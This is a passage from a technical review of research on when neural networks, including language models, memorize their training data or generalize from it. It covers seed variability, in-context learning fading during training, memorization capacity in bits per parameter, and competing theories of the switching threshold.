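Many of these later changes were not permanent. Accuracy on unambiguous sentences could rise, collapse and rise again, while the training loss and the accuracy on ordinary questions hardly moved. Qin and colleagues measured this with *total variation*, the average change in accuracy from one saved version of the network to the next:

TV = (1/|T|)·Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|.

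A full run has about 150 saved versions of the network, one every 2,000 steps. If accuracy alternates between 20% and 80% from one version to the next, the total variation is 0.6. If it rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there, the total variation is 1/150, or about 0.007. The measure can therefore distinguish a network that switches rules late from one that keeps switching.

In every mixture, the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0%, so each had committed fully to one of the rules. The less stable a run was, the less consistently it applied either rule at the end. The mixture determined how likely each outcome was:

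- With almost only one kind of statement, more runs were stable, and they usually followed the rule that this kind favours.
- With a more balanced mixture, more runs were unstable. Those that did settle could settle on opposite rules, as at 10% right-branching statements.
- Some seeds remained unstable in every mixture.

Different random seeds can also lead to different algorithms near the lower threshold for Markov chains, but there the competing circuits make different predictions on the training data. In question formation, both rules give the same output for every training question, so a network that drifts from one rule to the other makes no errors on those questions for training to correct. The copied statements may favour one rule, but training on them never directly penalizes a wrongly formed question.

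The size of the swings depends partly on the scoring. Accuracy counts only the network's top choice, so a small shift in probability between two auxiliaries can change many answers at once. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses the same task but reports the average probability the network gives the main auxiliary. On this measure, a network that gives the two auxiliaries nearly equal probability scores close to 50% instead of jumping between extremes. The stable runs at 0% and 100% don't leave this doubt about how much the probabilities differ.

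Averages over seeds can hide the split. An average of 50% could mean that half the networks follow each rule, or that all of them were switching between the two. Qin and colleagues found two clear clusters only after leaving out the unstable runs. Murty and colleagues counted the seeds whose accuracy eventually crossed 80%, so their count may include networks that did not keep following the hierarchical rule.

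### Too few sentence structures to learn a rule

The kind of sentences in the training data affects which rule a network learns, and their variety affects whether it learns a general rule at all. Qin and colleagues measure diversity by the number of distinct grammatical structures, or *syntax trees*, among the statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" use different words but have the same tree, so they count as one. This measure differs from the number of tasks in the earlier experiments, because the network here has the same two tasks throughout.

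Qin and colleagues counted a run as committed to a rule if its final accuracy was above 95% or below 5%. With 50,000 centre-embedded statements, the result depended on how many structures the statements used. With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks did not commit to either rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably committed to the hierarchical rule.

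They call the first regime memorization, though the networks did more than store whole sentences. A network trained on statements with a single structure applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that structure or a similar one, even though no training question had that structure. On sentences with very different structures, its accuracy fell to about 25%. Similarly, the linear regression networks trained on narrow caps handled new tasks well only near the training tasks. With five structures, accuracy no longer depended on how closely a test sentence resembled the training statements, so the network had begun to extend the rule more widely.

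More diversity can favour the wrong rule. Qin and colleagues also trained networks on data with 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements, varying only the number of structures among the centre-embedded ones. The same three regimes appeared, but at high diversity the networks committed to the linear rule. In linear regression and Markov chains, more tasks led to a solution that worked on new tasks, whereas here more variety made the networks more consistent in applying a rule that gives the wrong answer on every unambiguous sentence.

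### Natural text and separate solutions

The question-formation grammar has only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models. But similar disagreement between seeds had already appeared in networks trained on natural sentences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a new output layer.

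On ordinary test sentences, the 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on sentences for which a common shortcut fails, namely assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, the shortcut wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object swap places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would have given 50%.

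The networks' scores covered a wide range, and even the best was only modestly above chance, so the networks did not divide neatly between two perfectly applied rules. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions, and that networks may need stronger built-in biases to reach the same one. The question-formation results suggest that changing the training sentences could also help, although Qin and colleagues did not test this on BERT.

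Later research, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that grouping the 100 networks by their scores on the shortcut test gives essentially the same groups as grouping them by *loss basin*. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, separated from other basins by a barrier of higher loss. The networks that relied on the shortcut had therefore reached different solutions from those that did better, even though all 100 started from the same pretrained weights. The unstable question-formation runs may be different, because a single network could switch repeatedly between the two rules while its training loss stayed low.

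## Language models trained on text

Language models train on text that isn't divided into tasks. A web page may contain a recipe, a review and an argument about football, with no labels showing which rule produced which sentence. Researchers therefore can't count the tasks in a collection of text or write down its ideal memorizing and generalizing predictors. Instead, they can give a model input that conflicts with what it has memorized and see which it follows, or track its abilities through training using *checkpoints*, the saved versions of a model that some developers publish.

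Bryan Chan and colleagues argue that text resembles the artificial data in that context is only sometimes useful. A model has no useful context at the beginning of a document and has to rely on its weights, but later the context often contains something to learn from. If their gating theory of the image task also applies to text, a language model should use its weights for whatever it has memorized well and the context for the rest.

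### A memorized city against the city in the prompt

Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions and their answers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset. One question was "Where does Kaitlyn live? Only give the name of the city," and its answer was Kingston. Four of the name–city pairs used real names and cities, and four used random strings of letters. The questions contained no clue to the answers, so the model could learn the answers only by storing them in its weights.

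The experimenters then put a contradictory sentence before each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg." The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times:

| Name | City in the fine-tuning data | Answer to the question alone | Answer after "lives in Kjheergg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | Buenos Aires | Buenos Aires | Kjheergg |
| Liz | London | London | Kjheergg |
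| Kaitlyn | Kingston | Kingston | Kingston |
| Wiesa | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kjee |
| Cxx1h | Lkkl | Lkkl | Kxxh |
| Trrrrqe | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa | Qtbnaaa |
| Vzbiik | Plooqujhd | Bratislava | Kjheergg |
| Mmojkr | Nwops | Milwaukee | Kjheergg |

The model followed the prompt for both pairs it had failed to memorize, but for only two of the six it had memorized. The gate would produce this pattern, although eight questions are very few. The answers Kjee and Kxxh match neither the memorized city nor the one in the prompt, so fine-tuning may also have damaged the model's ability to copy strange words.

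For Kaitlyn, the fine-tuned model gave Kingston a probability of about 89% and Kjheergg about 8%. Memorized answers also became more likely where the model still followed the prompt. For Liz, fine-tuning made London about 600 times as likely, though it remained extremely unlikely.

The fine-tuned model's answers also depended on which place the prompt named. When the experimenters used Toronto, the model almost always followed the prompt. When they wrote that each person lived in England, it answered London for everyone except Wiesa, whom it still placed in Warsaw. The answer London mixes the two strategies, like the storing network's answers in the two-slope example, because the model takes the country from the prompt and the city from its weights.

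Bryan Chan and colleagues showed that memorizing facts can weaken a language model's use of its context. They reported only one fine-tuning set and varied the test prompts, not the training data, so their experiment doesn't locate a threshold or show whether ordinary pretraining on text has the same effect.

### Unfamiliar tokens

One kind of in-context learning, the kind that works even on tokens the model has never seen, does fade during ordinary pretraining. A person reading "The gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective without having seen either word before. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do the same. Each token enters a model as a vector called its *embedding*, which training adjusts. To imitate an unseen token, they replaced a token's embedding with random numbers. They call in-context learning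 that still works after this replacement *structural*, and in-context learning with ordinary tokens *conditional*.

They first studied the MultiBERTs, versions of BERT that its developers trained from different seeds, and averaged the results over three of them. At each checkpoint, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal vectors, to separate nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences. They then tested the probe on sentences of the form "The ... is ..." with random embeddings in both gaps. Its accuracy on these sentences rose quickly at the start of training and fell to chance by the end.

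The models also came to rely less on context for familiar words. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the probe labeled words by their position early in the models' training and by their usual part of speech later. Context added less and less information beyond the word's embedding, and this decline came sooner for frequent words than for rare ones.

The result for random embeddings might mean only that the network represents unfamiliar tokens in a form that a probe trained on familiar ones can't decode. A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses the model's own predictions. Anand and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4B, a language model with published checkpoints, the prompt "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", with letters of the alphabet in place of X, Y and Z. They measured how much higher it scored Z than Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy became nearly perfect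 over training. With an unseen token as X, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance, even though both possible answers were still ordinary letters.

Pythia kept improving on the same task with familiar tokens, so it did not lose in-context learning in general. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a similar split in results averaged over two seeds. Further training first weakened a model's use of context, then restored it for familiar query symbols, with no comparable recovery for unseen ones.

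### Resetting the embeddings

To preserve the ability, Anand and colleagues adapted *active forgetting*, a method other researchers had used to help models learn new languages. It resets all the embeddings to new random values at regular intervals (every 1,000 steps in most of these experiments) without resetting the other weights. The network can't rely on information stored in an embedding, so it has to infer a token's role from the context.

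In small networks trained on artificial sentences, active forgetting preserved structural in-context learning but removed any preference for in-weights answers. Anand and colleagues therefore developed *temporary forgetting*, which stops resetting the embeddings after a set number of steps and then trains them normally. The network memorized frequent tokens and still used the context for rare and unseen ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a Zipf exponent of 1.5, accuracy on the rarest tokens was near zero under ordinary training and nearly perfect under temporary forgetting. The penalty on large weights that had slowed the fading in the image experiments did not help here.

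For a model trained on real text, Anand and colleagues tested only a variant applied during fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps on sentences from Wikipedia. At each step, they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, and afterwards restored the original ones. Accuracy on the "All X are Y" task with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. Fine-tuning on the same text without random embeddings left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. A text-trained model can therefore learn to handle unseen tokens quickly, but nobody has shown that resetting embeddings during large-scale pretraining would keep a model from losing this ability.

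### In-context answers that come and go

In larger models, in-context learning can rise and fall more than once during pretraining. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models with published training data, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026). In one test, the examples in the prompt label favourable film reviews "Negative" and unfavourable ones "Positive". A model that learns from the examples continues with the reversed labels, and a model that relies on its weights uses the usual ones. OLMo3 models switched back and forth between these behaviours during pretraining, although their accuracy with the usual labels was stable. On one set of reviews, the small models consistently relied on their weights, while the large ones often followed the examples.

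Another test uses arithmetic problems whose answers count upwards: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3. If the next problem is 68 − 60, a model can continue the count with 4 or calculate 8. OLMo3-32B calculated correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. This test does not separate memory from context as cleanly as the reversed-label test does, because counting and calculating each use both the examples and the weights. But it shows a language model switching between two procedures, much as some networks switched between grammar rules in the question-formation experiments.

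Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the swings. The training data were randomly shuffled, so no planned change in the mixture could have caused them. A single extra training step barely changed the models' answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Accuracy on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, so the model as a whole was not switching from one mode to another.

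Their own explanation is that circuits compete for limited capacity, and the data in each stretch of training determine which ones win. To test the role of the data, they continued training one checkpoint of OLMo3-32B on three selections of its pretraining data. With randomly chosen data, the model kept switching between counting and calculating. Of the other two selections, one had favoured counting in the original run and the other calculating, and the model settled on the favoured method each time.

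This is the most direct evidence from text that training data can determine which procedure a language model learns. But Wen and colleagues describe it as preliminary, and it covers only one model and one test. They also chose the data based on its earlier effect on that test, so the result does not show which property of the text mattered. It also does not show that the circuits were competing for capacity.

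Other studies of checkpoints have found in-context abilities that last. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether OLMo-2 models could give a new item the label that the prompt had given to other items of its class. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this with 67% accuracy after 630 billion tokens of training, and still could after 3.9 trillion. The 1-billion-parameter model never learned to do it. However, the study tested only five checkpoints of the larger model, so it could easily have missed swings as brief as those in OLMo3.

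*From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports an ability that grew late in training. An OLMo-2 model ranked the correct answer first on 53% of prompts at the end of its main training stage, and its released version did so on 69%. Between the two, the developers trained the model further on different mixtures of data and averaged three runs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer training from that of different data.

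### No measured threshold in task diversity

A single search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since June 2025 found no measurement of a task-diversity threshold in text pretraining, only studies of artificial data. One of them, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), trained transformers on sequences generated from artificial topics. Above a threshold in the number of tasks, the transformers first learned an in-context solution and later switched to a specialized one. The in-context solution lasted longer when there were more tasks. The search may have missed a measurement on text, but without one, the thresholds in regression and Markov chains apply to language models only by analogy.

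Even with a suitable measure of diversity in text, researchers would not know where to look for the threshold. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), which also uses artificial sequences, networks trained on more diverse data were less accurate at first but later overtook the others. An experimenter comparing two collections of text after a short training run could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Bits per parameter

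Researchers can measure how much information a model stores about a collection of text, even though they can't count the tasks in it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this by compression. A token takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode if the model gives it probability *p*, so the better the model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits the sequence takes.

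One experiment measured transformers' capacity to memorize by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. The sequences share no pattern, so a model can reduce its loss on them only by memorizing them. Without a model, each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of ½, each token takes 1 bit and the sequence takes 64, so the model has stored 704 − 64 = 640 bits about it.

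The total that a model stored rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. For a transformer with eight layers and 6.86 million parameters, the maximum was 25.1 million bits:

1. Per parameter, this is 25.1 million / 6.86 million ≈ 3.7 bits.
2. It is enough to store 25.1 million / 704 ≈ 35,700 complete sequences.
3. With a million sequences in the dataset, the model could store only about 25 of the 704 bits in each, on average.

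Their models stored an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits, and 3.8 bits when it took up 32, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data. The figures also don't carry over to every network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with its own transformers and random labels, and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

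Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with all duplicates removed. To separate memorization from general knowledge of the language, they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. The loss on new text rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded that capacity.

Morris and colleagues describe the change as the start of "grokking", but unlike the modular arithmetic experiments, theirs compared separate models trained on different amounts of data. They suggest that a model without room for every sequence has to store what the sequences have in common. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it by examining circuits.

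Inferring memorization from a model's output is risky. In a related measurement, models trained on very small datasets could always complete a training sequence exactly when given its first 32 tokens. With larger datasets, this success rate fell until it almost equalled the rate for unseen sequences. An exact completion of deduplicated text can therefore come from general knowledge of the language.

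Modern language models train on far more data than they could store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. This is a long extrapolation, since they measured capacity on models with at most about 20 million parameters.

The analogy with the second Markov-chain threshold, which may come from limited capacity, is also loose. Morris and colleagues measure the information in individual sequences, while the Markov experiments count tasks. A model too small to store most of its training sequences may still be able to store many tasks, since each task produced thousands of sequences. A lower loss on new text doesn't show that the model learns in context, because general statistics stored in the weights could also lower it.

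### Four phases of agreement between seeds

Models trained on the same text from different seeds can become less alike while each of them improves. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured agreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' next-token predictions on 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases:

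| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How often each token occurs overall |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Tokens that fit the context, differently with each seed |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | Tokens that fit the context, more alike across seeds |

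Two models' predictions can agree less even as both improve. Suppose there are four possible next words, and both models give each word a probability of 25%, so their predictions are identical. Later, both predictions improve by giving the correct word 60%, but they now differ because each model gives most of the remaining 40% to a different wrong word.

The last phase began at about the time induction heads form. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincide. The learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected their timing.

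Other specialized heads appear in the same period. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". By step 2,000, the 14-million-parameter model had nearly reached its final performance, and two heads in its third layer had begun to attend strongly from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Ablating the heads the study identified worsened performance. The models may therefore disagree most while building the circuits that use context, although neither study tests this connection.

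Agreement between seeds depended strongly on token frequency. During the third phase, it levelled off at a fairly high value for frequent tokens but kept falling for rare ones, on which the models ended training further apart than they had started. Agreement was also higher for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words tend to be frequent, but a regression that considered these properties together supported the main results.

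Fehlauer and colleagues do not test why frequency matters. A likely reason is that every model gets many corrections on a frequent word, in many contexts, so the data largely determine the prediction, while a rare word brings only a few corrections, so the initial weights and the order of the data have more influence. The table-like predictor in the gating theory behaves similarly. If this explanation is right, more text should bring the seeds closer together on rare words, provided the models are large enough to use it. The smallest Pythia models hardly reconverged, even though they trained on the same text as the larger ones.

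## What sets the switching point: speed, capacity, complexity or underfitting

On artificial tasks, one network switches from memorizing to generalizing at about 94 Markov chains, and another at more than 16,000 regression vectors. Researchers have proposed four explanations for where the switch falls. All four predict that a network memorizes when trained on few tasks and generalizes when trained on many, so observing the switch doesn't show which is right. They differ in what else they predict will move the switching point.

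| Explanation | Why a network generalizes | What should move the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The generalizing circuit forms before memorization is complete | Slowing down either circuit, even with the same data and network |
| Capacity | The network can't store all the tasks | The size of the network |
| Complexity | Training favours simple solutions until the evidence against them is strong enough | How complex the memorizing solution is, and how much it lowers the loss |
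| Underfitting | The network has learned only the simplest parts of the memorizing solution | The statistics of the training tasks, even if their number stays the same |

A network can also generalize first and memorize later. What determines the first solution to appear may therefore not determine whether it lasts.

### Speed: two circuits and one supply of error

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* turned Reddy's suggestion that memorization and in-context learning develop at different rates into a quantitative theory. Nguyen and Reddy trained a one-layer transformer on a simplified version of the labelled-image task. They generated *K* random vectors and gave each a fixed label, +1 or −1. Each training sequence contains 100 labelled vectors followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them, so the network can either copy the label from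 the context or memorize it. The number of vector–label pairs, *K*, takes the place of the number of tasks. When *K* was far below 10,000, the network memorized the labels and never learned to copy them, whereas it learned to copy without memorizing when *K* was far above 10,000.

The theory assumes that the two strategies work independently. The attention layer copies, the feedforward layers memorize, and the network adds up their scores. Each strategy affects the other only by reducing the error that is left to learn from. The crossing point follows in five steps:

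1. Let *c* be the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label. It starts at ½ and falls as the network memorizes.
2. The copying part learns at a rate proportional to *c*/*N*, where *N* is the number of labelled items in the context. The more the network has memorized, the more slowly it learns to copy.
3. Progress towards copying therefore depends on the total signal so far, S(t) = 2∫c dt. If the network memorizes nothing, *c* stays at ½ and S(t) = t.
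4. Copying appears abruptly when this total reaches N·√(2π)·exp(−β₀), where β₀ is how strongly the attention layer matches identical items at the start of training. This is the learning time for copying.
5. As the network finishes memorizing, *c* falls to zero and the total levels off. Its final value is the learning time for memorization. If it is smaller than the learning time for copying, copying never appears.

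The threshold is the value of *K* at which the two learning times are equal. Nguyen and Reddy could not derive the memorization time, so they trained feedforward networks separately and found that it grows in proportion to K^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to

(N·exp(−β₀))^(1/0.7).

For example, suppose β₀ is zero and choose the scale so that the threshold is 10,000 pairs when *N* = 100. Copying needs a total signal of about 251 with 100 items in the context and about 501 with 200.

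| Pairs to memorize | Total signal available | Result with 100 items | Result with 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 154 | Memorizes | Memorizes |
| 20,000 | 407 | Learns to copy | Memorizes |
| 40,000 | 662 | Learns to copy | Learns to copy |

Doubling the context length therefore raises the threshold from 10,000 pairs to about 27,000. In the transformer, the threshold grew with context length to the power of 1.41, close to the theory's prediction of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. This is good evidence for the race, because the exponent used in the prediction came from networks that only memorized and were never given a context. The theory also predicts that runs with different random seeds will learn different algorithms near the threshold, because small differences in β₀ greatly change how long copying takes to learn.

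Another successful prediction is that balancing the labels makes copying harder to learn. In a random context, the query's label is slightly more likely to be the more common one, because the matching item is part of the count. This bias pushes the copying part in the right direction at the start of training. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, the network failed to learn to copy on many more seeds, and the threshold rose sharply. Two datasets with the same number of pairs can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

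The theory is less convincing about what happens after copying appears. Copying leaves little error, so memorization slows greatly but continues. According to the theory, copying then fades only if training penalizes large attention weights. As the network memorizes more, copying lowers the loss less, and the penalty gradually weakens copying. In the one-layer transformer, copying did fade when the penalty was heavier on attention than on the feedforward layers. But in the image experiments of Singh and colleagues, in-context learning faded without a penalty on large weights. Those experiments also contradict the independence assumption, because the two strategies shared the second attention layer, and progress on one helped the other.

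### Capacity: too many tasks to store

Capacity is the simplest explanation. A network too small to memorize all the tasks must do something else, and the more parameters it has, the more tasks it should take to reach that point. Above that number of tasks, further training should never lead to memorization.

According to the theory of the race, if a network can't finish memorizing, *c* never falls to zero, the total signal grows without limit, and copying must eventually appear. If the total levels off, the network had enough capacity to memorize the data, and copying appeared only because it was faster. In the feedforward network that Nguyen and Reddy measured, the total levelled off at every dataset size from 500 to 50,000 pairs. The largest size is five times the threshold, so capacity does not set the threshold in this system.

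The data can also produce what looks like a capacity limit. If some pairs are much more common than others, with frequencies that follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, most of the remaining error comes from rare pairs the network has not memorized. The total signal may then keep growing even in a network that could store every pair.

Results on other tasks are also evidence against the capacity explanation. Networks that grok modular addition fit every training example before they generalize, so they can't be generalizing because they lack the capacity to memorize. The same is true of any network that first generalizes and later memorizes its training tasks. On Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues moved the first threshold by changing only the speed of one circuit.

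The best evidence that capacity sets the switching point is the second Markov-chain threshold, where experiments on a separate model of the memorizing circuit pointed to a limit on decoding. But the threshold is an extrapolation, and nobody has shown that a larger network would move it if the speed of learning stayed the same.

Network size alone is weak evidence that capacity sets the switching point. Larger networks often have higher thresholds, but Park and colleagues attribute this to faster memorization. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues found the same effect when they widened the feedforward layers, and they attribute it to a weaker preference for simple solutions. They also point out that limited capacity may explain why a network doesn't store every task, but not why it learns the rule that generated the tasks instead of storing some and ignoring the rest.

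### Complexity: evidence against simplicity

Carroll and colleagues attributed transient ridge to a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* quantifies a similar idea by describing training as Bayesian updating over two strategies. The simpler, generalizing strategy starts out more probable, but each training sequence adds evidence for the memorizing one.

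The network's prediction is then a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. After *N* training steps, the weight on memorization is 1/(1 + exp(−η)), with

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Ideally, a predictor's complexity would be the length of the shortest program that implements it, but nobody can compute that in general. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore compress each predictor's code and data and use the smallest size they obtain. The memorizing predictor's data include the list of tasks.

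The researchers fit the other three constants to the networks' predictions. A larger α makes evidence accumulate more slowly as training continues, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the overall weight of the evidence.

Suppose that α = β = 0.5 and γ = 1, that the generalizing predictor compresses to 100 bits and the memorizing one to 1,600, and that memorizing lowers the loss by 0.1. The complexity term is then ln 2 × (40 − 10) ≈ 20.8, and the evidence is 0.1·√N.

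| Training steps | Evidence | η | Weight on memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 15.8 | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| 43,200 | 20.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 62,500 | 25.0 | 4.2 | 98.5% |

Now double the number of tasks. The memorizing predictor compresses to about 3,100 bits, because its list is twice as long. Suppose that its advantage in loss also falls to 0.05. The complexity term rises to 31.7, and the weights become equal only after about 401,000 steps, more than nine times as late. In general, the time at which memorization overtakes generalization is

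N* = [ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

The formula predicts that the time to transience grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, because the complexity rises while the advantage in loss shrinks. If the two predictors become practically identical, the predicted time goes to infinity.

### How well the complexity formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks, varying the width of the feedforward layers, the input length and the task dimension. In each case, they fitted the three constants on some combinations of task diversity and training time and checked the predictions on others. The figures below are averages over all the experiments.

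| Task | What the network predicts | Match with the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The next ball drawn from one of the training urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 |
| Linear regression | The output for a new input | R² of 0.97 |
| Classification | The label of a noisy copy of an item in the context | Agreement of 0.92 |

On the urn task, the time to transience did grow faster than linearly with the number of urns, but the two longest times were longer than the formula predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues had lowered the learning rate during these runs because this made training follow the formula more closely, and they suggest that the effect of lowering it wore off over time.

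The urn experiments also raise doubts about how to interpret the regression threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that, with enough tasks, further training only brings the network closer to the generalizing solution. With many urns, Wurgaft and colleagues instead saw a slow drift towards memorization. If regression behaves the same way, a network trained on more tasks than the threshold would also memorize eventually, but too slowly to observe in a run of ordinary length. The urn results alone can't establish this, because the two tasks may differ.

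The good fit shows that loss, complexity and training time together are enough to predict the switch on these tasks, but not that training weighs complexity against loss. The formula has no separate term for how quickly each circuit learns, yet slowing one circuit doubled the first Markov-chain threshold without changing either predictor's loss or complexity. The fitted constants might account for such a change, but then they would have to depend on how the particular circuits learn.

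Modular addition is another difficulty, because a network that groks it memorizes first, even though memorization is the more complex solution there. This doesn't refute the formula, which applies to mixtures of tasks, where memorization fits the training data better. But it does show that networks don't always learn the simpler solution first, and Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking also requires a difference in learning speed.

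Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed length may be a poor measure of what a transformer needs to implement a predictor. They also fitted the formula only to the networks' behaviour on training tasks, and only where two strategies were enough to describe that behaviour, whereas the Markov-chain task has four.

### Underfitting: the simple part of memorization

Turnbull and Simon argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that, on linear regression, a network that generalizes is only partway towards memorizing, so their explanation doesn't need two competing solutions.

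The earlier example with slopes +1 and −1 shows how this can happen. After one example at x = 1, the memorizing estimate is tanh(4y), an S-shaped function of the observed y. The best approximation of the form *a*·y is 0.8·y, which is the ridge estimate. With a y³ term added, the best approximation is about 1.23·y − 0.20·y³. The table compares the average squared errors of these estimates.

| Estimate of the slope | Value when y = 0.4 | Error on slopes +1 and −1 | Error on the new slope 0.4 |
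|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8·y (ridge) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 1.23·y − 0.20·y³ | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| tanh(4y) (memorizing) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

A learner that adds these terms in order improves on the training slopes at every step, but on the new slope it does best after the first step and then gets worse. It would appear to learn ridge regression and then forget it, although it was approaching the same memorizing function all along.

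The slopes +1 and −1 give the same linear term as the standard normal distribution because they have the same mean (0) and variance (1). The cubic term depends on the *fourth-order statistic* of the slopes, the average of w⁴ minus 3, which is zero for the standard normal distribution and −2 for the two slopes. If each training sequence had a new slope drawn from the standard normal distribution, the best cubic coefficient would be zero.

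### The argument in more dimensions

With several examples and dimensions, the terms are polynomials in all the numbers in the input. Only terms of odd degree contribute:

1. **Degree one** applies the average of the training tasks to the new input.
2. **Degree three** multiplies each output by its own input, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by the new input. This gives an estimate of the current task, including tasks that were not in training.
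3. **Degree five and above** pull the estimate towards the stored tasks. The third-order statistics of the tasks enter fully at degree five and the fourth-order statistics at degree seven.

The degree-three estimate only approximates ridge regression. With *L* examples in *d* dimensions, Turnbull and Simon calculate that it recovers about L/(L + d + 1) of the true task on average. For 16 examples in eight dimensions, this is 16/25, or 64%. The approximation is close only when the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions.

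If we replace the list of training tasks in the memorizing formula with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, the formula becomes exactly ridge regression, but with the list's mean and covariance instead of those of the distribution the tasks came from. The two solutions therefore differ only because a finite list's mean and covariance differ slightly from the distribution's, and because the list has higher-order statistics that a normal distribution lacks.

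To explain why the terms appear in order, Turnbull and Simon analyse kernel regression, which uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. For the common kernels they study, low-degree terms need fewer training sequences than high-degree ones. They derive this using approximations, which they checked against numerical calculations.

They also trained networks with fixed random features, in which only the output layer learns. With eight tasks in four dimensions, the error on new tasks fell, then rose after about ten million sequences as the network learned degree-five terms. This network can't develop an induction head or any other new internal circuit, so generalization can appear and fade without competition between circuits.

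### Generalizing from four tasks

If only the mean and covariance matter for generalization, a very short list of tasks should be enough. In three dimensions, the smallest list with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction has four tasks, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With fewer tasks, some direction would have no variance.

Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on such a list, with 96 examples per sequence. For these numbers, the degree-three term should recover 96% of the true task. The network began to do well on new tasks after about a million sequences, and its error was still close to the ideal after almost a billion. The theory predicts that it would eventually memorize the four tasks, but much later, because higher-degree terms take far longer to learn.

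The experiment shows that a learner doesn't need thousands of tasks to generalize. But its fixed features make memorization unusually slow, so a transformer might not generalize from four tasks. The result also comes from a single run, with tasks chosen to suit the theory. The transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues closely matched the memorizing solution on up to about 64 random tasks. The experiment is closer to the linear attention studied by Lu and colleagues, which also stops depending on the particular training tasks at about one task per dimension.

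### The same number of tasks with different statistics

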